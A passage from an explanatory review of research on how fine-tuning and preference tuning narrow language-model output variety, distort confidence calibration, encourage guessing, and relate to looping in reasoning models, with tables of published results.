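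Think and Instruct both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Two models wrote the worked solutions for Think's SFT data, while Instruct's data came from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero went through only reinforcement learning, starting from the base model. The table gives semantic variety as a share of the base model's, averaged over the 15 tasks.

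| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

DPO reduced variety by 4 percentage points in Think and 23 in Instruct, so the method alone is a poor predictor of how much variety is lost. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data matter more. Solutions from only two models are likely to resemble each other, so SFT on them leaves little variety for DPO to remove. Broader SFT data seem to have delayed the loss without preventing it, since Think and Instruct ended up with about the same level of variety.

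Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT version, not the base model, so its 62% comes from retraining a model that had already fallen to 38%. This is good evidence that SFT can restore variety, but it doesn't show what the broader data would have done to an untouched base model. The two datasets also differ in more than their number of sources. Instruct's leaves out the reasoning and adds examples of calling software functions.

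RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety but improved much less than Think did. It answered 50% to 61% of grade-school maths problems correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and its stories were no better than the base model's. Variety also depended on the kind of reward, with the version rewarded for following format instructions keeping 99% of the base model's variety on average and the one rewarded for working code keeping 88%.

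Karouzos and colleagues also had the Think models answer without reasoning first. Variety barely changed, while accuracy on the grade-school problems fell by 18 points. The similarity of the final answers therefore doesn't come from writing out the reasoning. The researchers attribute the loss of variety to the model's parameters rather than the output format. The test supports that conclusion for the reasoning format, but it didn't remove the rest of the chat format.

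### Favourites that base models already have

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that tuning mostly exposes a narrowness that comes from pretraining. In their first experiment, they sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models at each stage of tuning. After SFT, the answers to most requests were already very similar, and later stages made them only slightly more similar. Nearly the same requests had the most uniform answers after SFT and at the end of tuning. But this comparison doesn't include the base models, so it can't show whether SFT created the similarity.

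Fortier and colleagues used SFT to train the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [something]", none of them about the topics they would test. For most test topics, the tuned model still had a clear favourite comparison, which it could not have learned from the training examples. They then added one metaphor for each test topic. When the added metaphor used the model's existing favourite, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers. The model did not adopt metaphors that compared the topic to food. After training on one that called time a sandwich, its most common answer was still that time is a river, at 48%.

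Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify such convergence but can't introduce it. Their follow-up weakens the second claim, because the model adopted an implausible metaphor after it was repeated five to seven times in a training set of fewer than 1,000 examples. A stock phrase could easily recur more often than that in a commercial assistant's SFT data.

Their more persuasive evidence comes from base models without any tuning. When the prompt simply announced a metaphor about time, the base model's answers were varied and included a rubber band and a worm. Adding "Sure! Happy to help." to the start of the prompt produced these favourites:

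| Base model | Time | Nostalgia | Doubt | Language | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | river, 87% | time machine, 30% | shadow, 51% | bridge, 21% | light, 33% |
| OLMo 3 7B | thief, 85% | blanket, 31% | shadow, 30% | bridge, 56% | candle, 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | thief, 76% | ghost, 16% | shadow, 37% | bridge, 43% | lighthouse, 34% |

A few polite words can therefore produce much of the narrowing that people associate with tuning, which fits the nudging experiments. The result also suggests that the base model's variety comes from the many kinds of writer who might offer a metaphor about time. The polite opening rules out most of them. Even before tuning, the base model may have produced mostly the same few metaphors when writing as an assistant.

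However, these base models may already have been trained on chatbot text. Fortier and colleagues suspect this of Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the others to converge. The researchers also tested only five metaphor topics, and the effect varies greatly between them. Every model has one dominant answer for time, but Qwen3's most common answer for nostalgia makes up only 16% of its answers. People might well give "river" and "thief" too, so without human answers the table can't show how much of this convergence is excessive.

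### Why tuning might narrow output

One proposed cause is that raters like familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that raters tend to favour the response that a base model gives a higher probability, even when two responses are equally correct. Skobelev and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate reward model would also learn this bias.

Its effect follows from the formula for the RLHF optimum. If the reward includes a bonus of λ times the log of a response's starting probability, training raises that probability to the power 1 + λ/β. With λ and β both at 0.1, if one of two equally good metaphors starts out three times as likely as the other, it ends up nine times as likely. This could explain how a mild preference for river metaphors becomes a strong one. It explains the preference for the number 97 less well, because text-davinci-002's order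 of preference seemed unrelated to davinci's, although davinci wasn't its actual base model.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the training objective itself. With common rewards and penalties, even an ideally trained model would concentrate on a few responses. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, a 55% preference among raters made one good response nine times as common as the other. More data wouldn't help, because the concentrated result is the one that best satisfies the objective.

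The post on RLHF and mode collapse argues instead that the KL penalty should protect variety, because distributions that are close together must have similar entropies. Both arguments are valid, and the outcome depends on how large β is compared with the differences in reward. The post warns that its bound may be too loose to matter in practice.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing the penalty may help preserve variety, because RL-Zero was trained without one. The theory gives no reason to expect this, since without a penalty the best policy produces only top-scoring responses. RL-Zero's variety more likely comes from its simple rewards, which can give many different answers the same score, and from how little training changed the model.

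The structured templates used for chat may also reduce variety, as Yun, An and colleagues (2025) report in *The Price of Format*. Two other observations support this. janus got fairly evenly spread random numbers from text-davinci-002 by having it imitate a Python interpreter, but the same code worked much less well inside a chat. The polite opening in Fortier and colleagues' prompts also narrowed the output of models that had no tuning, so a format can have this effect without any change to the parameters.

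The evidence suggests a mixture of causes. Neither the raters' bias nor the KL-regularized objective can explain the 62% of semantic variety that Think lost at SFT, because that loss came before any preference tuning. They could explain the 23 points that Instruct lost during DPO. Format can't be the whole explanation, because Think and Instruct are both chat models but had very different amounts of variety after SFT.

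### Variety among good answers

Most of these figures count wrong or irrelevant answers toward variety. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measured variety only among good answers, and found that preference-tuned models can be more varied than base and SFT models by this measure. This can happen even if tuning makes the full set of answers much more alike. For example, a base model might write 16 different answers, four of them good, while a tuned model writes only six different answers, all good.

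Karouzos and colleagues tested the same idea on tasks with checkable answers, comparing the loss of semantic variety among all answers with the loss among correct ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained when they looked only at correct answers, so almost all the lost variety consisted of mistakes. The share that remained was 38% on MBPP, another programming set, and 57% to 64% on mathematics. It was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, so most of the variety lost there was among acceptable answers.

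Variety is also useful on problems with one right answer, where a common method is to sample many solutions and take the most frequent final answer. With 16 attempts per grade-school maths problem, this raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to about 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points from 93%. The base model's 16 attempts together still did worse than a single attempt by Think. This method lowers accuracy when a model's most frequent answer is wrong, as it is on many questions about popular misconceptions. It lowered every model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built from such questions.

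These results leave the question open for stories and opinions. There is no list of correct stories to filter by, and a judge biased toward conventional writing would remove unusual stories along with bad ones.

### Measuring against people

A base model's variety isn't necessarily the right amount. Skobelev and colleagues compare models with people instead, using the probability that two independent answers to the same question match. For the four possible words after "So long and thanks for", this probability is 0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08², or about 0.33, the same as for three equally likely words. The researchers divide the model's matching probability by the human one. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means its answers are more varied than people's.

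Skobelev and colleagues applied this ratio to four small tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. Each prompt contained a description of a demographic group and a question from one of three large opinion surveys. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were considerably less varied than those of real people in the group. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had a median ratio close to 1. In a second test, the models wrote programs, and the researchers measured how similar the programs' structures were. Both Gemma models' programs were less varied than those of human programmers, while both Qwen models' programs were more varied.

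SFT on human answers brought the models' variety closer to people's, whether it had started too high or too low. After about 3,000 survey examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. But the match could get worse early in training, when the models had seen little data. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.22, which means it had lost more than half of its effective choices.

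Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose people choose between two answers equally often, but small samples lead some training runs to a 60–40 split and others to 40–60. The runs are right on average, but two answers from the same run match 52% of the time instead of 50%. Random errors of this kind always reduce variety. A model whose answers start out more evenly spread than people's can still end up too varied if training hasn't yet taught it which answers are common.

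Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from human answers to the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. But the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, it reaches 1 after 100 tokens, and the bound no longer limits the gap. The guarantee is useful for survey answers, but it doesn't show that SFT would restore the variety of essays.

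### Getting variety back

The survey experiment is one of the clearest successes in restoring variety, but it relies on many people's answers to similar questions, and ordinary SFT data often contain only one response to each prompt. For a model with broad uses, Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing responses from several sources. Judging by Instruct, this may only delay the loss of variety until DPO.

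Prompting can restore some variety without further training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask the model for several answers along with their probabilities, and report that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as it was when they asked for one answer at a time. It works because a model that gives the same metaphor whenever it is asked for one has to produce others to fill a list of five. The method shows that a tuned model can still produce the alternatives. It is less suitable for long texts, since five full essays won't always fit in one response, and later ones depend on those before them.

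A base model and a tuned model can also generate text together, with the base model adding variety and the tuned model keeping the text coherent. In the nudging experiments, the tuned model took over where the next word was uncertain, and the branching factor fell. A combination meant to preserve variety would have to leave some of those uncertain choices to the base model, which is also most likely to go wrong there.

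Another suggestion, from a participant in the forum debate, is to label each rating in the training data with the person who gave it, so that a model could learn many individual tastes instead of their average. A user could then get varied answers by asking for ones that different raters, including invented ones, would prefer.

Dierking and colleagues tested two remedies for narrow viewpoints. The first was a short round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in which the model only had to identify which answer matched a given view. This raised Llama 3.1's success rate at taking either side on request from near zero to over 90%, while its default view mostly stayed the same. The identification questions closely resembled the test questions, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the format.

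Their second remedy, stance-distribution matching, changes the RLHF objective. The developer specifies how often each view should appear, and training charges the model for departing from those shares. In the ideal solution, the share of each view is proportional to

(its share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − α) × (its target share)^α,

where α, between 0 and 1, is larger when the charge is stronger. If ordinary RLHF would produce one view 98% of the time and the target is an even split, α = 0.5 gives shares of about 87.5% and 12.5%. In two preliminary tests with a Llama 3 8B model, the method moved the mix of views on one value closer to its target while a separate reward made the model favour one side of another value.

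In theory, this remedy should do little harm to coherence, because it changes how often each view appears but not the relative probabilities RLHF gave to responses within a view. In the practical version, language models rate the stance of each answer, and training compares the overall mix of stances across many prompts with the target. Each answer can therefore argue for one side throughout, while the variety comes from differences between answers. The tests cover free-text replies to short everyday scenarios, so they don't show whether the same holds for texts of several thousand tokens.

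## Tests of confidence before and after tuning

A tuned model that gives the same answer in all 16 samples appears certain. If the question has one right answer, researchers can check whether that certainty is justified.

### Measuring calibration

A model has good confidence calibration if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. To test this, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

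| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.09.

Perfect calibration gives an ECE of 0. This model is overconfident, mainly on its highest-confidence answers. Papers differ in how they form the groups and average the gaps, so ECE values from different papers aren't strictly comparable.

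A low ECE doesn't make the confidence useful. The model in the table gets 72 answers right. If it gave every answer a confidence of 0.72, its ECE would be 0, but a user couldn't tell which answers to check. Many papers therefore also report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Entropy calibration is a different property, since it compares average uncertainty over whole texts and doesn't depend on whether anything in them is true.

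Researchers can measure a model's confidence by reading off the probability it assigns to an answer, estimating that probability from many sampled answers, or asking the model to write down how sure it is. A model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 but write that it is 95% sure.

### The first comparisons

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest models gave to the letters closely matched how often those letters were correct. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

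In what they call a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested RLHF-tuned models. Calibration looked very poor, but applying a temperature of 2.5 to the answer probabilities largely corrected it on three evaluations. With two options, this temperature changes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to about 0.86 and 0.14, keeping their order.

Since one temperature worked for all three evaluations, RLHF seems to have mostly exaggerated the models' existing preferences between answers. This may not hold outside exam questions, because Li and colleagues found that tuning also reorders the likely next words in stories. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive training might do damage that a temperature change can't fix. Changing the temperature also helps only when reading the probabilities of answer letters. Writing a long text at a temperature of 2.5 would produce many unsuitable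 tokens.

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Two charts compare the probability GPT-4 gave to answer options with how often those options were correct, using part of MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The report describes the pretrained model as highly calibrated and says that post-training hurt calibration significantly. On multiple-choice questions from a separate set of exams, the base and RLHF versions were equally accurate on average, so tuning seems to have changed GPT-4's confidence more than its knowledge.

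Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprint these charts in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and describe them as showing GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. The original caption uses only the terms "pre-trained" and "post-trained", so readers can't use the charts to separate the effect of RLHF from that of other post-training.

The size of the error also varies with the model and the subject. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right on 93% of the medical exam answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its answers with a similar probability. The paper does not compare either model with its base version.

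### Asking a model how sure it is

Users of a commercial chatbot often can't see the probabilities it assigns to its answers, but they can ask it to state one. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested this approach on five tuned models. They first estimated each model's probability for an answer by sampling ten responses and counting how many agreed. They then asked the model for either one guess or four, each with a probability of being correct, and used the guess with the highest stated probability. The table gives the ECE on SciQ, a set of science questions, and on TruthfulQA.

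| Model | SciQ, sampling | SciQ, one guess | SciQ, four guesses | TruthfulQA, sampling | TruthfulQA, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 | 0.451 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.445 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 | 0.432 | 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.409 | 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.405 | 0.231 |

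Asking for one guess helped only a little on SciQ and made both Claude models worse, while asking for four helped every model on both datasets. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternative answers. Reasoning step by step before answering did not improve the stated confidence.

Some of the apparent advantage over sampling may come from the researchers' use of the default top-p of 0.7 when sampling the Claude models. This setting removes less likely answers, so the models look more certain than they would if sampled from their full probabilities.

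Better calibration didn't always make confidence more useful. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, asking Llama 2 for one guess cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.151 to 0.071, but its score for separating right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.865 to 0.793. Because all five models were tuned, these results can't show whether their stated confidence is as well calibrated as a base model's probabilities.

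### Why a reward favours certainty

Suppose a model meets many questions that look alike to it, and answer A is right for three quarters of them while B is right for the rest. If the model gives A a probability of q, its average log loss is

−0.75 ln q − 0.25 ln(1 − q).

The expected log loss is lowest at q = 0.75, where it equals 0.56 nats. At q = 0.99 it is 1.16 nats, because the loss is large whenever the answer is B. Training with log loss therefore favours probabilities that match how often each answer is correct.

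Suppose that training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 + 0.5q, which is highest when the model always answers A (q = 1). The KL penalty limits this shift, but not by much if β is small. With β = 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.75, the optimal probability of A is above 0.99, even though A is right only 75% of the time.

This sharpening can make an overconfident model more accurate than a calibrated one, which is a benefit as long as nobody relies on its probabilities. Suppose a calibrated model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the two possible answers to every question. A sampled answer is then right 52% of the time, while a model that always gives the more likely answer is right 60% of the time.

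Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument about log loss to free-text answers. If a base model is 70% confident on certain questions but right on only 60% of them, making its favoured answers less likely on those questions would lower its log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower its log loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy to learn.

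To make the adjustment, a model must be able to estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to arrive at each answer. That is plausible when the question is the capital of France, but not when it is a mathematics problem that the model has to work through. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, and gives no reason to expect it after preference tuning or when a model reasons before answering.

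### Calibration of free-text answers

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments, on models from several families with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of trivia and factual questions and two of mathematics problems. They sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They measured confidence as the share of responses in the largest group.

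| | Answering directly | Reasoning first, on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Nearly all well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Tuned models | Often overconfident | Underconfident on grade-school problems, overconfident on harder ones |

Small base models were about as well calibrated as large ones, unlike in Kadavath and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. Base models' calibration also differed little between one-word and full-sentence answers.

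The underconfidence comes from how this test defines confidence, which is the share of responses that give the most common answer. When a model works through a question 50 times, some attempts go wrong in different ways. The most common answer might appear in only 60% of the responses and still almost always be right.

The researchers compared three versions of Mistral 7B to find out which stage of tuning matters. The base model and the SFT version were better calibrated than the version that had also been through DPO, as the theory predicts, since SFT uses log loss and DPO doesn't. Calibration and variety can therefore change at different stages, because SFT caused most of the loss of variety in one of the pipelines that Yang and colleagues studied. A model can learn to phrase its answers more uniformly without becoming surer of the facts in them, and grouping answers by meaning ignores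 the change in phrasing. The comparison covers only one model family and one DPO recipe.

*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024), by contrast, found that fine-tuning LLaVA and Qwen-VL, which take images as well as text, improved calibration on more datasets than it harmed. The fine-tuning was supervised, so this result doesn't contradict the explanation above, but it is evidence against the idea that any further training makes a model overconfident.

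### Rewards for confident wording

A reward can also change the confidence a model expresses. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a random confidence score out of 10, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When two copies of a response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even if the response was bad. A language model trained on such rewards would learn to claim high confidence whatever it wrote.

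Ordinary preference data rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the reward models were rating unfamiliar text. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) looked at ordinary phrases of certainty and doubt instead. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored plain answers highest, at an average of 4.03, followed by answers with phrases stressing certainty, at 0.82. Answers with phrases expressing doubt scored lowest, at −1.86. People relied on the plain and emphatic answers about equally often, at 86% and 89%, but on the doubtful ones less than 10% of the time. Raising the temperature didn't stop language models from favouring emphatic phrases over doubtful ones, so correcting a model's probabilities may leave its wording as confident as before.

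Leng and colleagues also asked models for a confidence score out of 10 before and after PPO. After PPO, the scores clustered near the top. The researchers conclude that PPO worsened calibration, but their results are mixed. When Llama 3 8B answered directly, its expected calibration error (ECE) was lower after PPO on four of six datasets. For Mistral 7B, it was slightly higher on five of six.

The Llama result is compatible with rising confidence, because accuracy rose too. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4% after PPO, and ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.173. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence rose from about 92.6% to 93.7%, and ECE fell because accuracy rose by more.

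### Grading that rewards guesses

Good calibration doesn't stop a base model from inventing facts. A model that gives each of three possible birthdays a probability of one third may be perfectly calibrated, but the reader sees only the sampled text, which will contain one of the three dates, usually with no sign of doubt.

Kalai and colleagues show that some errors of this kind are unavoidable for a calibrated base model. They build on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but then it would no longer match the text it learned from.

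Tuning could teach a model to give that answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model that is only 10% sure does better on average by guessing. Their argument about incentives is sound, but they don't measure how much benchmark scores influence what developers train.

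They propose telling the model in each question to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). A model that is 90% sure gains 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

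### Restoring calibration

Most repairs adjust the probabilities after tuning. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) added a small component that predicts a temperature for each token, instead of using a single temperature, since RLHF may distort some predictions more than others. They report calibration 10% to 50% better than with earlier methods on three benchmarks, without losing the improvements from RLHF. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instead uses the base model to correct the tuned model's confidence, without changing any parameters. This requires access to the base model, which users of most commercial systems don't have.

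Other fixes retrain the model. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes poor calibration to preference collapse, in which preference tuning puts too much probability on the favoured response, a tendency that carries over to exam questions. The paper proposes further fine-tuning on knowledge from the relevant subject. Some models can regain calibration this way without losing performance. For models that further fine-tuning for performance has pushed past that point, the paper adds a penalty on calibration error to the training objective.

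Leng and colleagues changed the reward. One of their methods trains the reward model to prefer high confidence scores on good responses and low ones on bad responses. The other, PPO-C, removes the confidence score from a response, has the reward model judge the rest, and then adjusts the reward to

r + 2 × (r − average reward) × (s − 0.5),

where r is the reward without the confidence score and s is the stated confidence, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If a response scores one point above average, a stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to its reward. If it scores one point below, the same confidence costs it 0.8.

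When Llama 3 answered CommonsenseQA directly, PPO-C lowered the ECE from 0.173 to 0.046 and slightly raised accuracy. But the score for separating right answers from wrong ones only rose from 0.582 to 0.584, where 0.5 is chance. The training had lowered the model's stated confidence overall, but hardly improved how well that confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On grade-school mathematics without written reasoning, where the model got only about 10% of the answers right, its ECE was still 0.80.

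These repairs improve results on particular tests, but none of them shows that the newest systems are well calibrated. The broadest comparison here, by Nakkiran and colleagues, dates from November 2025. It includes tuned models prompted to reason, but not the reasoning models released in 2026.

### From exam questions to long texts

The answer to a multiple-choice question is one letter, and the answer in a free-text test is usually one fact or number. But a biography may contain 20 claims, and good calibration on single claims doesn't show whether the errors are spread across many biographies or concentrated in a few.

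The claims also depend on one another. A base model could pass every exam test and still become overconfident as soon as it relies on something it has made up. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, and Kadavath and colleagues mention the same difficulty when they ask models to judge their own answers.

The researchers showed a model one of its own answers and asked whether it was true. The model's probabilities for "true" were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50% without worked examples in the prompt, but reasonably accurate with 20 examples. The tests included whole computer programs and written solutions to mathematics problems, so a model can usefully judge answers longer than a phrase. Showing it several alternative answers for comparison helped less with these longer responses than with short ones. A single true-or-false judgment also doesn't show where an error is in the response.

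The theory gives little reason to expect good calibration over a long text, even from a base model. It applies only if the model can predict roughly what it will end up claiming before it starts, and a model beginning a ten-page essay probably can't.

Overconfidence also makes errors in a long text harder to find. One way to detect invented facts is to sample several answers and look for disagreement. If a base model spreads its probability over several possible dates for an event, its samples will disagree, but a tuned model that puts 99% of its probability on the wrong date will repeat it in nearly every sample.

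## Observations of tuned models that still lose their way

Nearly every public chatbot has gone through SFT and preference tuning, so their long outputs show how fully tuning fixes the problem. Even one tuned model that falls into a loop proves that the problem persists. It doesn't show how common the problem is, because researchers tend to look where they expect failures, and it rarely reveals the cause. The model's own earlier output may be leading it off course, as happens with base models, tuning may have introduced a new fault, or the text may be longer than any the model saw in training.

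### Loops in reasoning models

Many instruction-tuned models rarely loop, but looping has returned in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models on 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses to each problem at six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens. A response counted as looping if it contained the same 30-item sequence at least 20 times. The table shows the results at temperature 0, which is greedy decoding.

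| Model | Responses that loop |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Looping decreased as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher settings, which is why most developers advise against running these models at low temperatures. QwQ-32B's rate rises from 4% under the strict definition to 49% if ten repeats of a ten-item sequence count as looping, but nearly all of the extra cases the researchers inspected were harmless, such as a solution that keeps reusing the same formula.

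The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models had especially low branching factors in Yang and colleagues' tests, yet some of them looped more than any other models in the table. Having few plausible next tokens doesn't by itself prevent looping.

The two OpenThinker3 models learned from solutions written by QwQ-32B. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher does, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning. Suppose that at some point in the teacher's solutions, the next step is a useful deduction 70% of the time and a restatement of the problem 30% of the time. The restatement is easy to imitate, so the student gives it the full 30%. But if the student hasn't learned which of five possible deductions is right, it splits the 70% evenly and gives each a probability of 14%. Greedy decoding then picks the restatement, which returns the student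 to the same point.

If this explanation is right, models should loop more on harder problems, and most of the models did. OpenThinker3 1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. The Phi-4 models looped more on problems they could solve, because they often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that they were about to present it.

To test the mechanism, Pipis and colleagues trained a small transformer to navigate simple mazes in which the correct turn was hard to learn and going back to the start was easy. The model looped at low temperatures. When the training examples included some wrong turns, a higher temperature mostly stopped the loops, but the model's routes still averaged 67 moves, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. The OpenThinker3 models likewise wrote longer solutions than their teacher, even at temperatures where they rarely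 looped. Raising the temperature therefore reduces looping but doesn't correct the underlying error.

In another maze, all the routes were equally good in the training data, but the trained model still slightly favoured the same ones each time. Its second choice stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits to a junction, although greedy decoding never took it. The model can't have learned this preference from its own earlier moves, so conditioning on its own output doesn't fully explain the repetition. Once a real model has started repeating itself, though, the probability it assigns to the next repeat rises towards 1, as in the older experiments on repeated sentences.

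Having another model continue a half-finished solution gives some idea of how much the existing text contributes to looping. On one AIME problem, the researchers stopped the student, OpenThinker3 1.5B, just before its final loop, then had both it and QwQ-32B continue the text five times with greedy decoding. The student looped every time and QwQ-32B never did, so the text wasn't too long to continue. On a second problem, they handed over the text much later, after the student had repeated the same mistake several times, and QwQ-32B got stuck in the same loop in all five attempts. A stronger model can apparently fall into a loop because of the text it is given, even if another model wrote it. At a temperature of 0.7, QwQ-32B still made progress from this point in 34 of 50 attempts, compared with 10 of 50 for the student.

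The results also give some evidence on whether training a model on its own output reduces looping. QwQ-32B, trained with reinforcement learning, looped in 4% of responses, while the R1-Distill model of the same size, trained on fixed solutions, looped in 37%. The exposure bias argument would predict this difference, but the two models' training data also differed. A closer comparison is between Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which is the same model with some light reinforcement learning added. The two loop at about the same rate.

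### Loops of thought

A model can also get stuck in a loop without repeating its words. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a test made of 700 problems that tend to cause loops. Some require long arithmetic, such as square roots to many decimal places, and others are puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. The researchers counted number loops, in which digits repeat, separately from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. The ranges below show the lowest and highest model results in each group.

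| Models | Number loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 base models | 14–21% | 0.2–2% |
| 5 instruction-tuned models | 18–25% | 0–3% |
| 12 open reasoning models | 9–30% | 4–45% |
| 6 hosted models, with and without reasoning | 4–19% | 0–5% |

Number loops look like the failure seen in base models, which also produce them. They can start without faulty reasoning, because the decimal expansion of a fraction often does repeat. The problems ask for at most 500 decimal places, so the model's mistake is not stopping when it should.

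Statement loops seem to come mostly from training models to reason. Duan and colleagues found statement loops on 1.7% of problems with the Qwen3 8B base model and 10.4% with the tuned reasoning model, while number loops hardly changed. In the 14-billion-parameter version, statement loops rose from 0.2% to 5.4%. Ordinary instruction tuning eliminated statement loops in Gemma 2 27B but raised number loops from 13.5% to 25%.

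Part of the increase in Qwen3 may come from the model trying harder to solve the puzzle, since a base model that guesses or wanders off topic never reaches the point where it would get stuck. But reasoning also gives a model new ways to repeat itself. The worked solutions that reasoning models learn from are full of restatements, checks and fresh starts, and Pipis and colleagues suggest that a struggling model falls back on these easy moves. In LoopBench, statement loops typically follow a run of sentences beginning with words like "But" and "Wait", as the model retries a problem it can't solve.

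To find out when a model's ideas start to repeat, Duan and colleagues sorted its hidden states for each sentence into 200 groups by similarity. Before a statement loop, the text began to cycle through the same few groups while the wording still varied. A detector based on the hidden states caught 64% to 76% of loops in advance, depending on the model, with an average warning of 37 to 51 sentences. It raised a false alarm on 24% to 34% of texts that never looped. Some of those texts may also have been cycling before they found a way out, which would mean that cycling doesn't always lead to a loop.

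LoopBench overstates how often these models loop in ordinary use. It contains problems chosen because they cause loops, and its instructions tell the model to write out every step. With moderate sampling, none of the models looped on more than 10% of the problems from AIME 2025. The R1-Distill model with 32 billion parameters looped on 7% of them, compared with the 37% that Pipis and colleagues found with greedy decoding on two years of the same contest.

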